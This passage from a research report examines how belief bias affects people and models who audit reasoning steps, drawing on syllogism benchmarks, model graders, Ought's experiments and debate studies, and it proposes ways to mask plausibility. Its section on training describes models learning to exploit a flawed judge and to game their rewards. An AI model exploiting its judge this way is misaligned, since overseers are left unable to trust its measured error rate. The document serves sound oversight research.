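Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent, as one would expect if the vector mainly corrected the threshold. Qwen3-14B's accuracy reportedly rose from 86.5 to 96.7 percent, which would be a real gain in ability. However, the paper also gives 96.7 percent for the same model reasoning step by step, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. A supervisor can use this method only with access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial systems.

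### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval, a regular series of language processing competitions, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to the content effect. Teams built systems to judge syllogisms by their form alone. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them.

The task had four subtasks, two in English and two in twelve languages, including German, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. All training examples were in English. In each pair, one subtask used plain syllogisms, and the other added irrelevant premises, called distractors, and asked systems to identify the premises the conclusion depended on. A step auditor has a similar job when only some of the child answers matter.

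Syllogisms have only 256 possible forms, of which 24 are valid, so a program that can identify the form can look up the verdict. At least nine teams scored a perfect 100 on plain English syllogisms. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument with letters for its terms, such as "All B are A. All C are A. All C are B." Ordinary code then identified the form and looked it up. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) also reached 100 by extracting the form and using a table. In these systems the language model only translates the argument and never judges whether the conclusion follows.

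The translation can still go wrong. French uses "chien" for both "dog" and "canine", so the premise that every dog is a canine became "every chien is a chien", and the code marked a valid argument as invalid. Muhamad's team fixed such errors by having the model rewrite everything in English first, and then scored 100 on plain syllogisms in all twelve languages.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tested which part of a system combining a language model with a theorem prover makes it accurate. Their 4-billion-parameter model translated each sentence into a logical formula, and the prover decided whether the conclusion followed. On 500 validation problems, this system was right 95.8 percent of the time, compared with 84.2 percent for the model judging the arguments by itself. When the model was given the formulas and asked to judge validity in place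 of the prover, it was right only 79.2 percent of the time and had the largest content effect of the three. The formulas still used English words for the terms, so the model could tell what the arguments were about. Translating an argument into logical notation evidently doesn't hide its content from the judge unless the English words are removed too.

*SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) used only small models, trained on a mix of ordinary language and logical notation. Its best combined score was 27.8 out of 100.

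In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026), five judges, each pairing one of three language models with a particular prompt, vote on whether an argument is valid. A formal solver decides only when they split three to two, using a logical form extracted by a model. Akinfaderin and Diallo reasoned that models disagree most when plausibility misleads some of them.

On the 960 training syllogisms, with separate portions for choosing judges and for testing, the solver raised accuracy from 93.4 to 94.3 percent. Accuracy rose from 90.2 to 94.5 percent on invalid arguments with believable conclusions but fell from 96.0 to 93.8 percent on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. The solver overruled the majority 30 times and was right 19 times. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

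All 11 wrong reversals rejected a valid argument because the model had misinterpreted a sentence before passing it to the solver. In one case, it took "there are no humans that are not made of glass" to mean that no humans are made of glass. When the solver was used on every argument, it accepted only about half of the valid ones. The design also can't help when all five judges make the same mistake.

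### How one mistake can cost 42 points

SemEval ranked the systems by a combined score:

combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Accuracy and content effect are in percentage points, and ln is the natural logarithm. SemEval's content effect differs from the measure of Bertolazzi and colleagues. It averages four gaps in accuracy: two between plausible and implausible arguments, and two between valid and invalid ones. A judge that accepts 90 percent of valid arguments and 30 percent of invalid ones, regardless of plausibility, still has a content effect of 10 points, because it is right about valid arguments more often than invalid ones.

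With this formula, even one mistake can also greatly lower the combined score. The test set for plain English syllogisms had 191 items, about 48 of each of the four types. One system that made a single mistake had a content effect of 1.06 points and a combined score of 57.68. Another made four mistakes and scored 95.81, apparently because it made one in each type and their effects cancelled out.

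Kartáč and colleagues worked out how large a content effect chance alone would produce. If a judge has the same accuracy a on all four types, with N items of each, the expected content effect is about:

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

With 48 items per type, an unbiased judge who is right 98 percent of the time should still show a content effect of about 2.3 points by chance, enough to reduce the combined score to less than half that of a perfect system. Even with 1,000 test items, one wrong answer lowers the combined score by more than 15 points. In simulations, only four submissions had content effects significantly different from those of an unbiased judge.

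Muhamad's team also tested Gemini 3 Flash without the lookup. It judged 98.4 percent of the English arguments correctly, with a content effect of 2.13. An unbiased judge with that accuracy would show an effect of about 2.0 on average. The model ranks far below the systems with perfect scores, but the test gives no good evidence that plausibility influenced it.

At this level, errors in the answer key matter too. Kartáč's team reviewed their own system's 21 validation errors and judged that ten came from wrong labels and nine from disagreements about the rules of logic, leaving only two clear mistakes. Muhamad's team gives one of Gemini's errors as an example of plausibility bias: no bikes are cars; every bike is a vehicle; so some vehicles are bikes. The official label is "invalid", but an auditor would be right to accept the argument. If any bikes exist, the second premise guarantees the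 conclusion, and the task assumes elsewhere that the things it mentions exist. The argument breaks only the traditional rules for syllogisms, because its conclusion doesn't depend on the premise about cars.

### Newer models and reasoning effort

Nguyen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and several other models on 5,000 Japanese syllogisms that were valid but had unbelievable conclusions. GPT-5-mini accepted 99.7 percent of them as valid, and the older GPT-4o accepted 79.5 percent. Since all the syllogisms were valid, a model that accepted everything would have scored 100 percent. The benchmark also does not include invalid arguments with plausible conclusions.

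Its most useful result for audits is that the smaller GPT-5-nano scored 98.8 percent at medium reasoning effort but 69.2 percent at minimum effort. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. A supervisor with thousands of steps to check may want to use minimum effort because it is cheaper, but that could bring back a bias that tests at medium effort did not find.

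*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. On average, models did 10.8 percentage points better when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and as large as 46.9 points for the weakest.

The materials make these gaps hard to interpret. Many of the syllogisms use nonsense words, and the researchers counted the conclusions of those syllogisms as unbelievable. Judging by their totals, 64 of the 82 items where logic and belief agree are invalid, while 58 of the 78 conflict items are valid. A model that answered "incorrect" to everything would therefore get 78 percent of the first group right and 26 percent of the second, a gap of 52 points without any belief bias. Some of the weakest models may have answered "incorrect"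 too often.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested models, including OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, on inferences about what is probable. It found that most leaned towards a fixed "yes" or "no" and that overall accuracy concealed this. A supervisor measuring a model's belief bias therefore needs equal numbers of all four types of item: valid and invalid arguments, each with believable and unbelievable conclusions.

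Research on confirmation bias, a related bias, gives some reason for caution about stronger models. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models, including GPT-5.1, revise a belief when new evidence contradicts it. Confirmation bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended reasoning suppressed it in one Qwen model. Because the task tests what models believe, the result does not show how they would judge whether a conclusion follows.

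These models are all smaller or older than the strongest systems of October 2026. Stronger models seem to be less biased on syllogisms, but these results can't establish how the newest ones behave.

### Right answers reached by faulty steps

Models that grade mathematical work face a task closer to a real audit, because the arguments are long and informal, and their conclusions are often correct. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models often reach correct final answers to olympiad problems through flawed reasoning. A grader that relies on the final answer will pass all of these flawed solutions.

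Graders that read the reasoning can also miss flaws in it. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a solution that inferred that something was "controlled" because it was "operational" and a "dispenser", without citing the rule that connects them. The formal checker rejected the step, but the model graders accepted it. *LogicGraph* attributes this to the graders favoring plausibility over entailment and supplying the missing rule themselves.

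The example is milder than the bad river step, because the missing rule was one of the rules in the problem. The solver had only failed to cite it, and a human marker might reasonably let that go. But if a model grader fills gaps without reporting them, the supervisor can't tell whether a missing premise was a given rule or a false one.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a student who made an error early in a proof. The student used Hall's theorem, which concerns matching the members of one group with those of another, but defined the groups wrongly. The theorem therefore did not apply, and the argument deserved no points. Model graders awarded credit for separate items in the marking scheme without considering that the early error had undermined the later ones. Their scores were also similar across repeated attempts, so a majority vote would not have helped. FregeLogic's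 method would also have failed, because it needs judges who disagree.

Model graders can treat a false statement as true because the question presents it that way. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a few problems accidentally asked for proofs of false statements. One was an "if and only if" claim about minimum spanning trees (the networks of lowest total weight connecting a set of points), which holds in only one direction. Some solvers noticed and gave a counterexample, but DeepSeek-V3 took off a quarter of the marks because the question expected a proof. On a false statement in algebra, human graders gave zero to submissions that "proved" it, while the model graders did not notice that it was false. In a step audit, a grader might likewise give the node's answer unearned credibility just because it is the answer under review.

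*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a model grader with no extra information about the problem overscored weak proofs, worth 0 to 2 points out of 7, by 1.7 points on average. This may not reflect belief bias, since a grader has much more room to err upwards than downwards on work near the bottom of the scale.

These cases show that model graders pass faulty reasoning, but not how often they do so because the final answer is correct. To measure that, researchers would need to put the same faulty step in two otherwise similar solutions, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, and compare how often graders find the fault. They would also need to pair valid steps with both kinds of answer, to separate graders' ability to detect faults from their readiness to report them.

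### Whether near-zero bias carries over to real steps

The near-zero content effects come from short syllogisms and mostly small models, so there is reason to doubt that they carry over to steps in real arguments. A syllogism takes one of a few hundred forms and includes everything the judge needs, whereas most real steps have no such list of forms and depend on unstated premises.

The models may also have kept part of their bias but become so good at syllogisms that the bias rarely changes their verdicts. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, still had a threshold for accepting conclusions that was about 1.1 standard deviations lower for plausible ones after reasoning. If the same shift remained on harder steps, where the model's d′ was only 1, it would accept 52 percent of invalid steps with plausible answers and 15 percent of those with implausible answers, and its content effect would be about 0.37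 instead of 0.095. This calculation assumes that the shift doesn't change with difficulty, which no one has shown for these models. Human belief bias, however, also grew when Stupple and Ball made syllogisms harder.

Reasoning models can also err in the other direction, by being too strict. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tested models on problems where formal validity and everyday interpretation give different answers. Models trained to reason preferred the formal answer, and the others preferred the everyday one. A judge this strict might fail a good step because it relies on the unstated premise that 6,650 is more than 350. If the supervisor tells it to be less strict, the plausibility of an answer can influence which unstated premises it accepts.

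## What biased verdicts do to an audited decomposition

A step auditor judges one node and its children, whereas people who judge a syllogism or an olympiad proof can see the whole argument. The supervisor combines many of these step verdicts to decide where an analysis went wrong. Ought, the organisation behind the factored cognition project, put people in the auditor's position and published the results in 2020.

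### Film reviews, one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* describes how Ought staff, acting as experts, read randomly chosen reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. For each review, an expert wrote a claim that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a small tree under the claim, which in its deepest version had subclaims supporting the main claim and short quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

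Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and the opposing quotations. They had to assume that all the subclaims were true and estimate "how likely is the root claim to be true", from 0 to 100 percent. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and answered a similar question. None of the judges saw the review. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. The deepest trees averaged 4.2 steps, with seven or eight judgments per step.

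A tree passed only if every step in it passed, and a step passed if enough of its judges gave a high enough probability. The results depended heavily on these thresholds. The counts below come from the precision, recall and accuracy that Ought reports for three rules.

| Rule for passing a step | True claims passed (of 24) | False claims passed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every judge above 29% | 9 | 1 |
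| About three quarters of judges above 50% | 12 | 8 |
| About half of judges above 75% | 6 | 4 |

Under the first rule, a tree that passed almost certainly had a true claim, but most true claims failed. Each tree had about 32 judgments, and one sceptical judge was usually enough to fail it. The second rule passed half of the true claims and nearly a third of the false ones. The best rule Ought found for the deepest trees passed ten true claims and one false one, but Ought chose it after seeing the data, so this result probably overstates how well the method works.

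Splitting the argument into subclaims did not clearly help. When judges saw only the main claim and quotations, the best rule passed nine true claims and two false ones. The judges also disagreed widely about the same step. They leaned towards yes, giving most steps an average probability above 50 percent even when the expert thought the claim was false.

Ought reports several limits of its experiment. The same person wrote each claim and its tree, and was told to pick claims that such trees could support well. The instructions to judges changed slightly during the experiment, and some judges saw several steps from one tree. Judges of the top step also had more text to read than judges who saw only a claim and quotations. Ought suggests that an even simpler task, such as judging arguments about arithmetic, might be a better place to start.

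### What the judges had to answer

Ought tells the judge to take the subclaims as given, so its question is close to the one a step auditor should answer. The right answer is 100 percent for a valid step, however absurd the main claim sounds, but it can be almost anything for an invalid step, because it then depends on how likely the claim is on other grounds.

Suppose a judge of the bad river step is asked how likely it is that the Nile is longer than the Thames, assuming that the Nile crosses several countries and the Thames stays in one. Anyone who knows the rivers should say about 100 percent. That answer is not a mistake, and telling the judge to set their beliefs aside would not help, because the question asks what they believe. The question therefore measures conditional plausibility (how likely the answer is given the child answers and everything else the judge knows) rather than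 validity.

As with the medical test described earlier, the answer depends on how likely the claim was beforehand. If the subclaims are three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, they raise the claim's probability from 10 percent to 25 percent, or from 90 percent to 96 percent. Irrelevant subclaims leave a claim that started at 90 percent where it was, and it passes all three rules in the table.

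The judges' answers therefore reflect how well the subclaims support the claim only if the judges have no prior view of the claim. This was nearly true for the film reviews. When judges saw only the main claim, their median answer was 50 percent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. So the experiment was a fairly good test of whether people can judge isolated steps, but it hardly tested what happens when they already believe the answer.

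Even without strong beliefs, judges missed gaps in the reasoning. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. None of the subclaims establishes that the reviewer wanted people to see the film's politics, and in fact the reviewer wanted them to see its artistic treatment of history. Every part of the claim appears in the subclaims, which may make the step seem complete, much as some invalid arguments seem valid because parts of the conclusion match parts of the premises. The second expert could not point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no passage in the review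 states that a subclaim is missing.

Another difficulty is that Ought did not record whether each step was a good inference. It compared each tree's verdict with the expert's view of whether the main claim was true, and the judgments of single steps with the probability that the expert gave the claim in question. In one tree, the claim was that a film's activists were high-school students, and the quotations from a review called them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer was describing immature adults, but only the rest of the review made this clear. A judge who found the claim likely given the quotations was reasoning sensibly, but still helped to produce what counted as an error.

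This scoring makes sense for Ought, which wanted to find out whether main claims were true, but it does not show whether the judges rejected the right step.

### Judges who already have a view

Auditors of real decompositions will rarely be as neutral as the judges of film reviews. Several recent experiments studied people with their own beliefs who judged claims with help from AI systems.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. In others, two AI systems argued for opposite answers. Researchers have proposed this format, known as debate, as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do.

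Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with a single adviser. The mainstream group and the sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. With a single adviser, the mainstream group fell from 63 to 56 percent, while the sceptics rose from 59 to 64 percent.

The source of an answer can strongly sway a judge. In the single-adviser sessions, according to totals calculated from Rahman and colleagues' counts, judges ended with the right answer 84 percent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37 percent of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Judges did worst when the adviser argued for a false answer that the judges already believed, ending with the right answer in only 19 percent of those sessions.

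Another experiment produced almost the same pattern. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model, which they knew was usually right, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that its own answer was right on exactly three of the four. After talking to the model, people moved towards its answer whether or not it was right, on average multiplying the odds they gave that answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong.

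They ended up right on 71 percent of the questions, compared with 75 percent for the model alone. They were right on about 82 percent of the questions where the model's original answer was right and on 37.5 percent (72 of 192) where it was wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Showing people arguments for both answers made them defer less and do better when the model was wrong, but it did not make them more accurate overall. In a second study, people who researched the answers online became more confident in the system's answers even when those were wrong.

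*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people, about half of whom started from a false general belief, on claims about little-known technologies. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser left it at around 50 percent. The debate group started below chance and had more room to improve, which makes the comparison less clear. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and the gap between their final scores, 57.6 against 48.8 percent, could easily be due to chance.

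The researchers also gave AI judges a true or false general belief in their instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate raised accuracy from 91 to 93 percent when the belief was true and lowered it from 13 to 8 percent when it was false. Other models improved somewhat after debate when given a false belief, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4 to 20 percent. Carro and colleagues note that the models may only have been following the instruction to take on a belief, so their resistance to correction may not resemble a person's.

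All of these judges had to decide what was true, and prior beliefs are legitimate evidence for that, so the results are not belief bias in the strict sense. They matter for audits because they show that someone who knows nothing about a subject, such as Lojban, still finds an answer plausible if it comes from a system that is usually right. The judges in the film experiment would no longer be neutral if they knew that a strong model had written every node. Replacing them with AI judges would not solve this. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that a false note credited to an expert overturned up to 40 percent of AI judges' correct verdicts, although the judges could check the evidence themselves.

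### A thousand audited steps

To see how plausibility bias could affect a whole audit, suppose an auditor checks 1,000 steps, of which 100 are invalid, and a tenth of the valid steps have unbelievable answers. The auditor fails steps at the same rates as the students in the third 1983 experiment. Those students were untrained and were judging syllogisms, so the rates are only an illustration, and a real auditor could do much better or worse.

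The number of invalid steps the auditor catches depends on how many of them have believable answers. The table compares an audit in which half of the invalid steps have believable answers with one in which 90 percent do.

| Type of step | Chance that the auditor fails it | Steps (half) | Failed (half) | Steps (90%) | Failed (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 9% | 810 | 73 | 810 | 73 |
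| Valid, unbelievable | 47% | 90 | 42 | 90 | 42 |
| Invalid, believable | 33% | 50 | 17 | 90 | 30 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 94% | 50 | 47 | 10 | 9 |
| All | | 1,000 | 179 | 1,000 | 154 |

The auditor catches about 64 percent of the invalid steps when half of them have believable answers, but about 39 percent when 90 percent of them do. The auditor's skill and the number of errors are the same in both audits.

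The supervisor sees only the totals, which are misleading. The audit that misses 61 bad steps reports 154 failures, while the one that misses 36 or 37 reports 179. Someone comparing two systems by how often their steps fail would prefer the system whose errors are harder to spot. About two thirds of the failures in the first audit, and three quarters in the second, are false alarms on valid steps.

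The second audit is probably closer to what a capable AI system would produce. Such a system has often learned the right answer in training, so even its badly supported steps tend to reach answers that look right, as in the olympiad solutions that reached correct results through flawed reasoning.

False alarms do more damage under Ought's rule that every step must pass. The auditor in the table rejects 12.8 percent of valid steps. If the verdicts are independent, a tree of four valid steps passes 58 percent of the time, and a tree of twenty passes 6 percent of the time. Asking more people to judge each step may not help much, because auditors who find the same answer unbelievable tend to reject the same step.

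### Estimating how many steps are bad

A supervisor who knows that the auditor makes mistakes can try to correct for them. Call the share of steps that the auditor fails the flag rate. It combines the invalid steps that the auditor catches with the valid ones that the auditor wrongly rejects:

flag rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false-rejection rate

Solving for the error rate gives:

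error rate = (flag rate − false-rejection rate) / (detection rate − false-rejection rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The supervisor can measure the auditor's detection rate and false-rejection rate by giving it test steps already known to be valid or invalid. Suppose that half of the invalid test steps have believable answers, as in the first audit, and that a tenth of the valid ones have unbelievable answers. The detection rate is then 63.5 percent and the false-rejection rate 12.8 percent. The flag rate in the first audit is 17.9 percent, so the estimate is (17.9 − 12.8) / (63.5 − 12.8), or 10 percent, which is the true share of invalid steps.

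The flag rate in the second audit is 15.4 percent. With the same constants, the estimated error rate is (15.4 − 12.8) / (63.5 − 12.8), or about 5 percent, but the true rate is still 10 percent. The formula is sound, but it uses the old detection rate of 63.5 percent, and the actual rate has fallen to 39 percent. The supervisor cannot tell this from the verdicts.

A weak auditor would not cause this problem if plausibility had no effect on them. Suppose an auditor catches 60 percent of invalid steps and wrongly rejects 20 percent of valid ones, whether or not the answers are believable. This auditor is less accurate than the biased one in the first audit, but the flag rate is 24 percent in both audits and the formula gives 10 percent both times, because the constants don't depend on how many answers are believable.

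A supervisor with a biased auditor could apply the formula separately to believable and unbelievable answers, if someone other than the auditor sorts them. In the second audit, 900 steps have believable answers, and the auditor fails 11.4 percent of them. In that group the auditor fails 33 percent of invalid steps and 9 percent of valid ones, so the estimate is (11.4 − 9) / (33 − 9), which is again 10 percent. The estimate is imprecise because those two rates are only 24 points apart. Even with 900 steps and both rates known exactly, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 19 percent.

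### Blame at the wrong node

Belief bias can also make a supervisor look for an error at the wrong node, most easily when a false parent answer follows validly from a false child answer.

Suppose a school plans to repaint its hall. One child answer is that the walls have an area of 30,000 square metres, when the correct figure is 300. The other is that a litre of paint covers 10 square metres. The node's answer is 3,000 litres, which follows from the two child answers. The auditor knows that no school hall needs 3,000 litres of paint, and so fails the step.

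Whoever redoes the step may divide the same numbers, get the same answer and fail the audit again. Or they may write 30 litres, because that is roughly what a hall needs. That answer is close to the truth but does not follow from the child answers, so an invalid step with a believable answer has replaced a valid one. The auditor in the table would pass it two times out of three. The wrong wall area is still in the tree, where the node that calculates the cost of plaster may use it.

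The child has an audit of its own, but that audit may not help. Suppose that the child's answer was false because its own step was invalid, and that 30,000 square metres looked believable to an auditor who saw the figure without the hall. At the 1983 rates, the child's auditor catches the bad step 33 percent of the time, and the parent's auditor fails the sound step 47 percent of the time. If the two verdicts are independent, the outcomes are:

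| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Auditors fail only the sound parent step | 31% |
| Auditors fail only the bad child step | 17% |
| Auditors fail both | 16% |
| Auditors pass both | 36% |

The auditors are nearly twice as likely to blame only the sound step as to blame only the bad one. A supervisor who finds one failed step above a false answer also has an explanation for that answer, and may stop looking without examining the child.

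Checking only whether the whole tree's verdict is correct, as Ought's experiment did, hides this mistake. If every step must pass, a tree with a false main claim gets the correct verdict when the auditor rejects any step, even a sound one.

False child answers also distort the estimated error rate, this time upwards. Suppose bad information at the bottom of the tree makes 30 percent of valid steps end in unbelievable answers, instead of 10 percent, and half of the 100 invalid steps have believable answers. The auditor then flags 20.4 percent of valid steps, and the overall flag rate rises to 24.7 percent. With the old constants, the formula gives an error rate of 23.5 percent. The supervisor would conclude that the reasoning had become much worse and might retrain whoever combines the child answers, even though the problem is the bad information at the bottom of the tree.

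### Training on the verdicts

AI developers also use human judgments to train models. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to score well on those predictions. If people prefer responses that are long, persuasive or close to their own views, training encourages those qualities whether or not the responses are accurate. In the paper's experiment, 369 people judged debates about detective stories, and rhetorical devices such as jargon and extra length moved their verdicts by an average of 8.6 points towards the side that used them.

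Rewarding individual steps should avoid some of this, because the model has to show sound reasoning at each node. But if the auditor's verdict depends on the answer, so does the reward. Suppose that a model earns one point whenever the auditor passes its step. At the 1983 rates, its average reward would be:

| Step | Believable answer | Unbelievable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Invalid | 0.67 | 0.06 |

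When the answer that logically follows is also the one people expect, valid reasoning earns more reward than invalid reasoning, so training strengthens valid reasoning. When the answer that follows is surprising, the model earns 0.53 for giving it and 0.67 for giving the expected answer without support. Because training strengthens whatever earns more reward, the model can learn to give the unsupported answer without intending to deceive anyone. The effect is worst on questions whose true answers would surprise the auditor.

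Carro and colleagues cite work in which training debaters with a weaker model as the judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They also cite a 2026 study in which debate training reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) compared with standard training on AI feedback. Neither result concerns belief bias in step audits, but together they suggest that training with a flawed judge can improve a model while also passing on some of the judge's flaws.

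The 1,000 steps from the first audit roughly show how both could happen at once. Suppose developers use the simplest kind of training, in which the model learns to imitate only the steps the auditor passed. The auditor passed 821 steps, including about 36 or 37 invalid ones. If the model learns to produce steps in the same proportions, its error rate falls from 10 to 4.4 percent. But 92 percent of its remaining invalid steps have believable answers, compared with half before training. The share of valid steps with unbelievable answers also falls, from 10 to 6 percent, so the model gives fewer surprising but well-supported answers.

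The same auditor flags 12.5 percent of the trained model's steps. The supervisor measured a false-rejection rate of 12.8 percent before training, so the formula gives an error rate just below zero. The supervisor would conclude that the model no longer makes invalid steps, although about one step in 23 is still invalid.

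## Procedures that keep plausibility out of the verdict

Telling auditors to ignore plausibility leaves much of the bias in place, so a supervisor who wants them to judge only the inference has to change the task. Forensic laboratories face the same problem, and *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* describes cognitive bias as subconscious and beyond the control of willpower. A supervisor can hide what the step is about or what answer was proposed, require the auditor to look for a counterexample, or measure the auditor's bias and correct for it.

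Hardly anyone has tested these procedures on experts judging whether a conclusion follows. Researchers have tested neutral symbols and logic solvers mostly on language models, and changes in reading order on students. Journals and crime laboratories withhold information from working experts, but studies of those systems measured other outcomes, such as which results get published or how often two examiners disagree.

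### Replacing the words with symbols

The strictest form of masking replaces an argument's terms with letters, so the auditor sees "all B are A; all C are A; so all C are B" and doesn't know that the argument is about roses and flowers. With no opinion about the conclusion, the auditor can't accept it immediately or stop looking for a counterexample because it sounds right. An invalid argument can still look valid, though, when its premises and conclusion all have the same form.

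The direct evidence comes from models. Muhamad and colleagues compared several ways of rewriting English syllogisms. Replacing the terms with letters in plain sentences raised accuracy from 92.1 to 99.0 percent and reduced the content effect from 10.6 to 2.1 points. Accuracy was 96.9 percent with first-order logic, which also uses symbols for "all" and "some", but only 77.5 percent with a notation that writes each sentence as a relation with its arguments. Masking can therefore lower accuracy if the result is hard to read.

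Masking doesn't give people the skill to judge the argument. In the 2018 experiment with abstract arguments, people picked the valid argument from a pair 64 percent of the time, a d′ of about 0.5. That is no better than the published estimates for syllogisms with ordinary words, although the participants and problems differed.

Replacing words with letters also fails when the step depends on what the words mean. "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" becomes "J is B, so J is not M", which an auditor has to reject. Most steps in a real decomposition depend on word meanings, so a supervisor can hide only the names that bring in the auditor's prior beliefs. The bad river step becomes "river A crosses several countries; river B stays in one; so river A is longer". The auditor can no longer rely on knowing that the Nile is long, but can still ask whether rivers that cross borders are generally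 longer.

Partial masking also helps with the school hall that seemed to need 3,000 litres of paint. If the child answers mention only a surface of 30,000 square metres and a coating that covers 10 square metres per litre, the auditor has no reason to object to 3,000 litres. The verdict is then "follows", and the false wall area is left to the child's own audit. But someone has to decide which words to hide, and hiding a name can remove knowledge needed to judge the step. For example, a step about a drug's side effects may be impossible to judge without knowing the drug.

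### Translating the step for a solver

A person or model can instead translate the child answers and the node's answer into logical formulas and use a theorem prover to check whether the node's answer follows from the child answers. The prover works from the formulas alone, so plausibility can affect the verdict only through the translation.

The example Muhamad's team printed to explain its method shows how easily a translation can go wrong. The original premises are that some housecats enjoy chasing mice and that any animal that enjoys this is a feline, and the conclusion is that all cats are animals. The translation changes the premises to "all felines are animals" and "all cats are animals" and the conclusion to "all cats are felines". Both arguments are invalid, so the verdict is right, but it applies to a different argument from the original.

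Mistakes that turn a bad step into a good one are worse. Some of the multilingual SemEval arguments included irrelevant sentences, and one version of the system from Muhamad's team sometimes turned an invalid argument into a valid syllogism by using one of those sentences as a premise. Its accuracy was 90.6 percent on these arguments, compared with 96.9 percent on the multilingual arguments without irrelevant sentences. Many nodes have child answers that don't bear on the conclusion, so auditors should expect this error. The solver in FregeLogic made the opposite mistake, rejecting valid arguments because a model had misread a sentence.

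A translator who believes the answer may also bias the formulas towards it. The supervisor could have one person translate the child answers into formulas before that person sees the node's answer, and have another translate the formulas back into English for comparison. These checks take extra work and catch only errors that show up in the English.

A prover will also reject ordinary good steps until someone supplies the missing premises, even obvious ones such as 6,650 being more than 350. Supplying them is tedious but useful, because each one becomes a written claim that someone can check. The translator must not add the premise "if the child answers are true, so is the node's answer", because it would make any step pass. Kartáč and colleagues also use their prover to find premises that make no difference to validity. In a decomposition, the supervisor could use this to see which child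 answers a step depends on.

So far the teams have tested these systems on syllogisms. Specialist subjects may be harder even before any translation. Akinfaderin and Diallo cite a 2025 study in which language models given no worked examples scored between 23 and 70 percent on biomedical syllogisms.

### Deriving an answer before seeing the proposed one

Putting the premises first is not enough. Lambell and colleagues found that reading order did not change how much belief influenced students, although the students could see the conclusion within seconds in either order. A stronger procedure withholds the node's answer until the auditor has written down what follows from the child answers, so the auditor cannot accept the node's answer on sight or look for support for it. In some experiments, but not all, students who produced their own conclusions showed no belief bias.

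Forensic scientists have turned the idea into a procedure. A fingerprint examiner who compares a suspect's clean print with a smudged one from a crime scene may begin to see the suspect's features in the smudge. In a 2015 letter titled *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and Meissner proposed linear sequential unmasking to address this. The examiner first analyses the crime-scene print alone and states a level of confidence. The examiner then sees the suspect's print, and rules limit how far the first analysis may change. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) links the FBI's adoption of a linear approach partly to its wrong identification of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, in the investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Government inspectors had found that circular reasoning contributed to that error.

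Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the method to expert decisions in general, on the grounds that the order of information can change a decision. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with the information that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. A forensic pathologist, for example, starts with the body. A step auditor following these rules would read measurements before interpretations and the proposed answer last.

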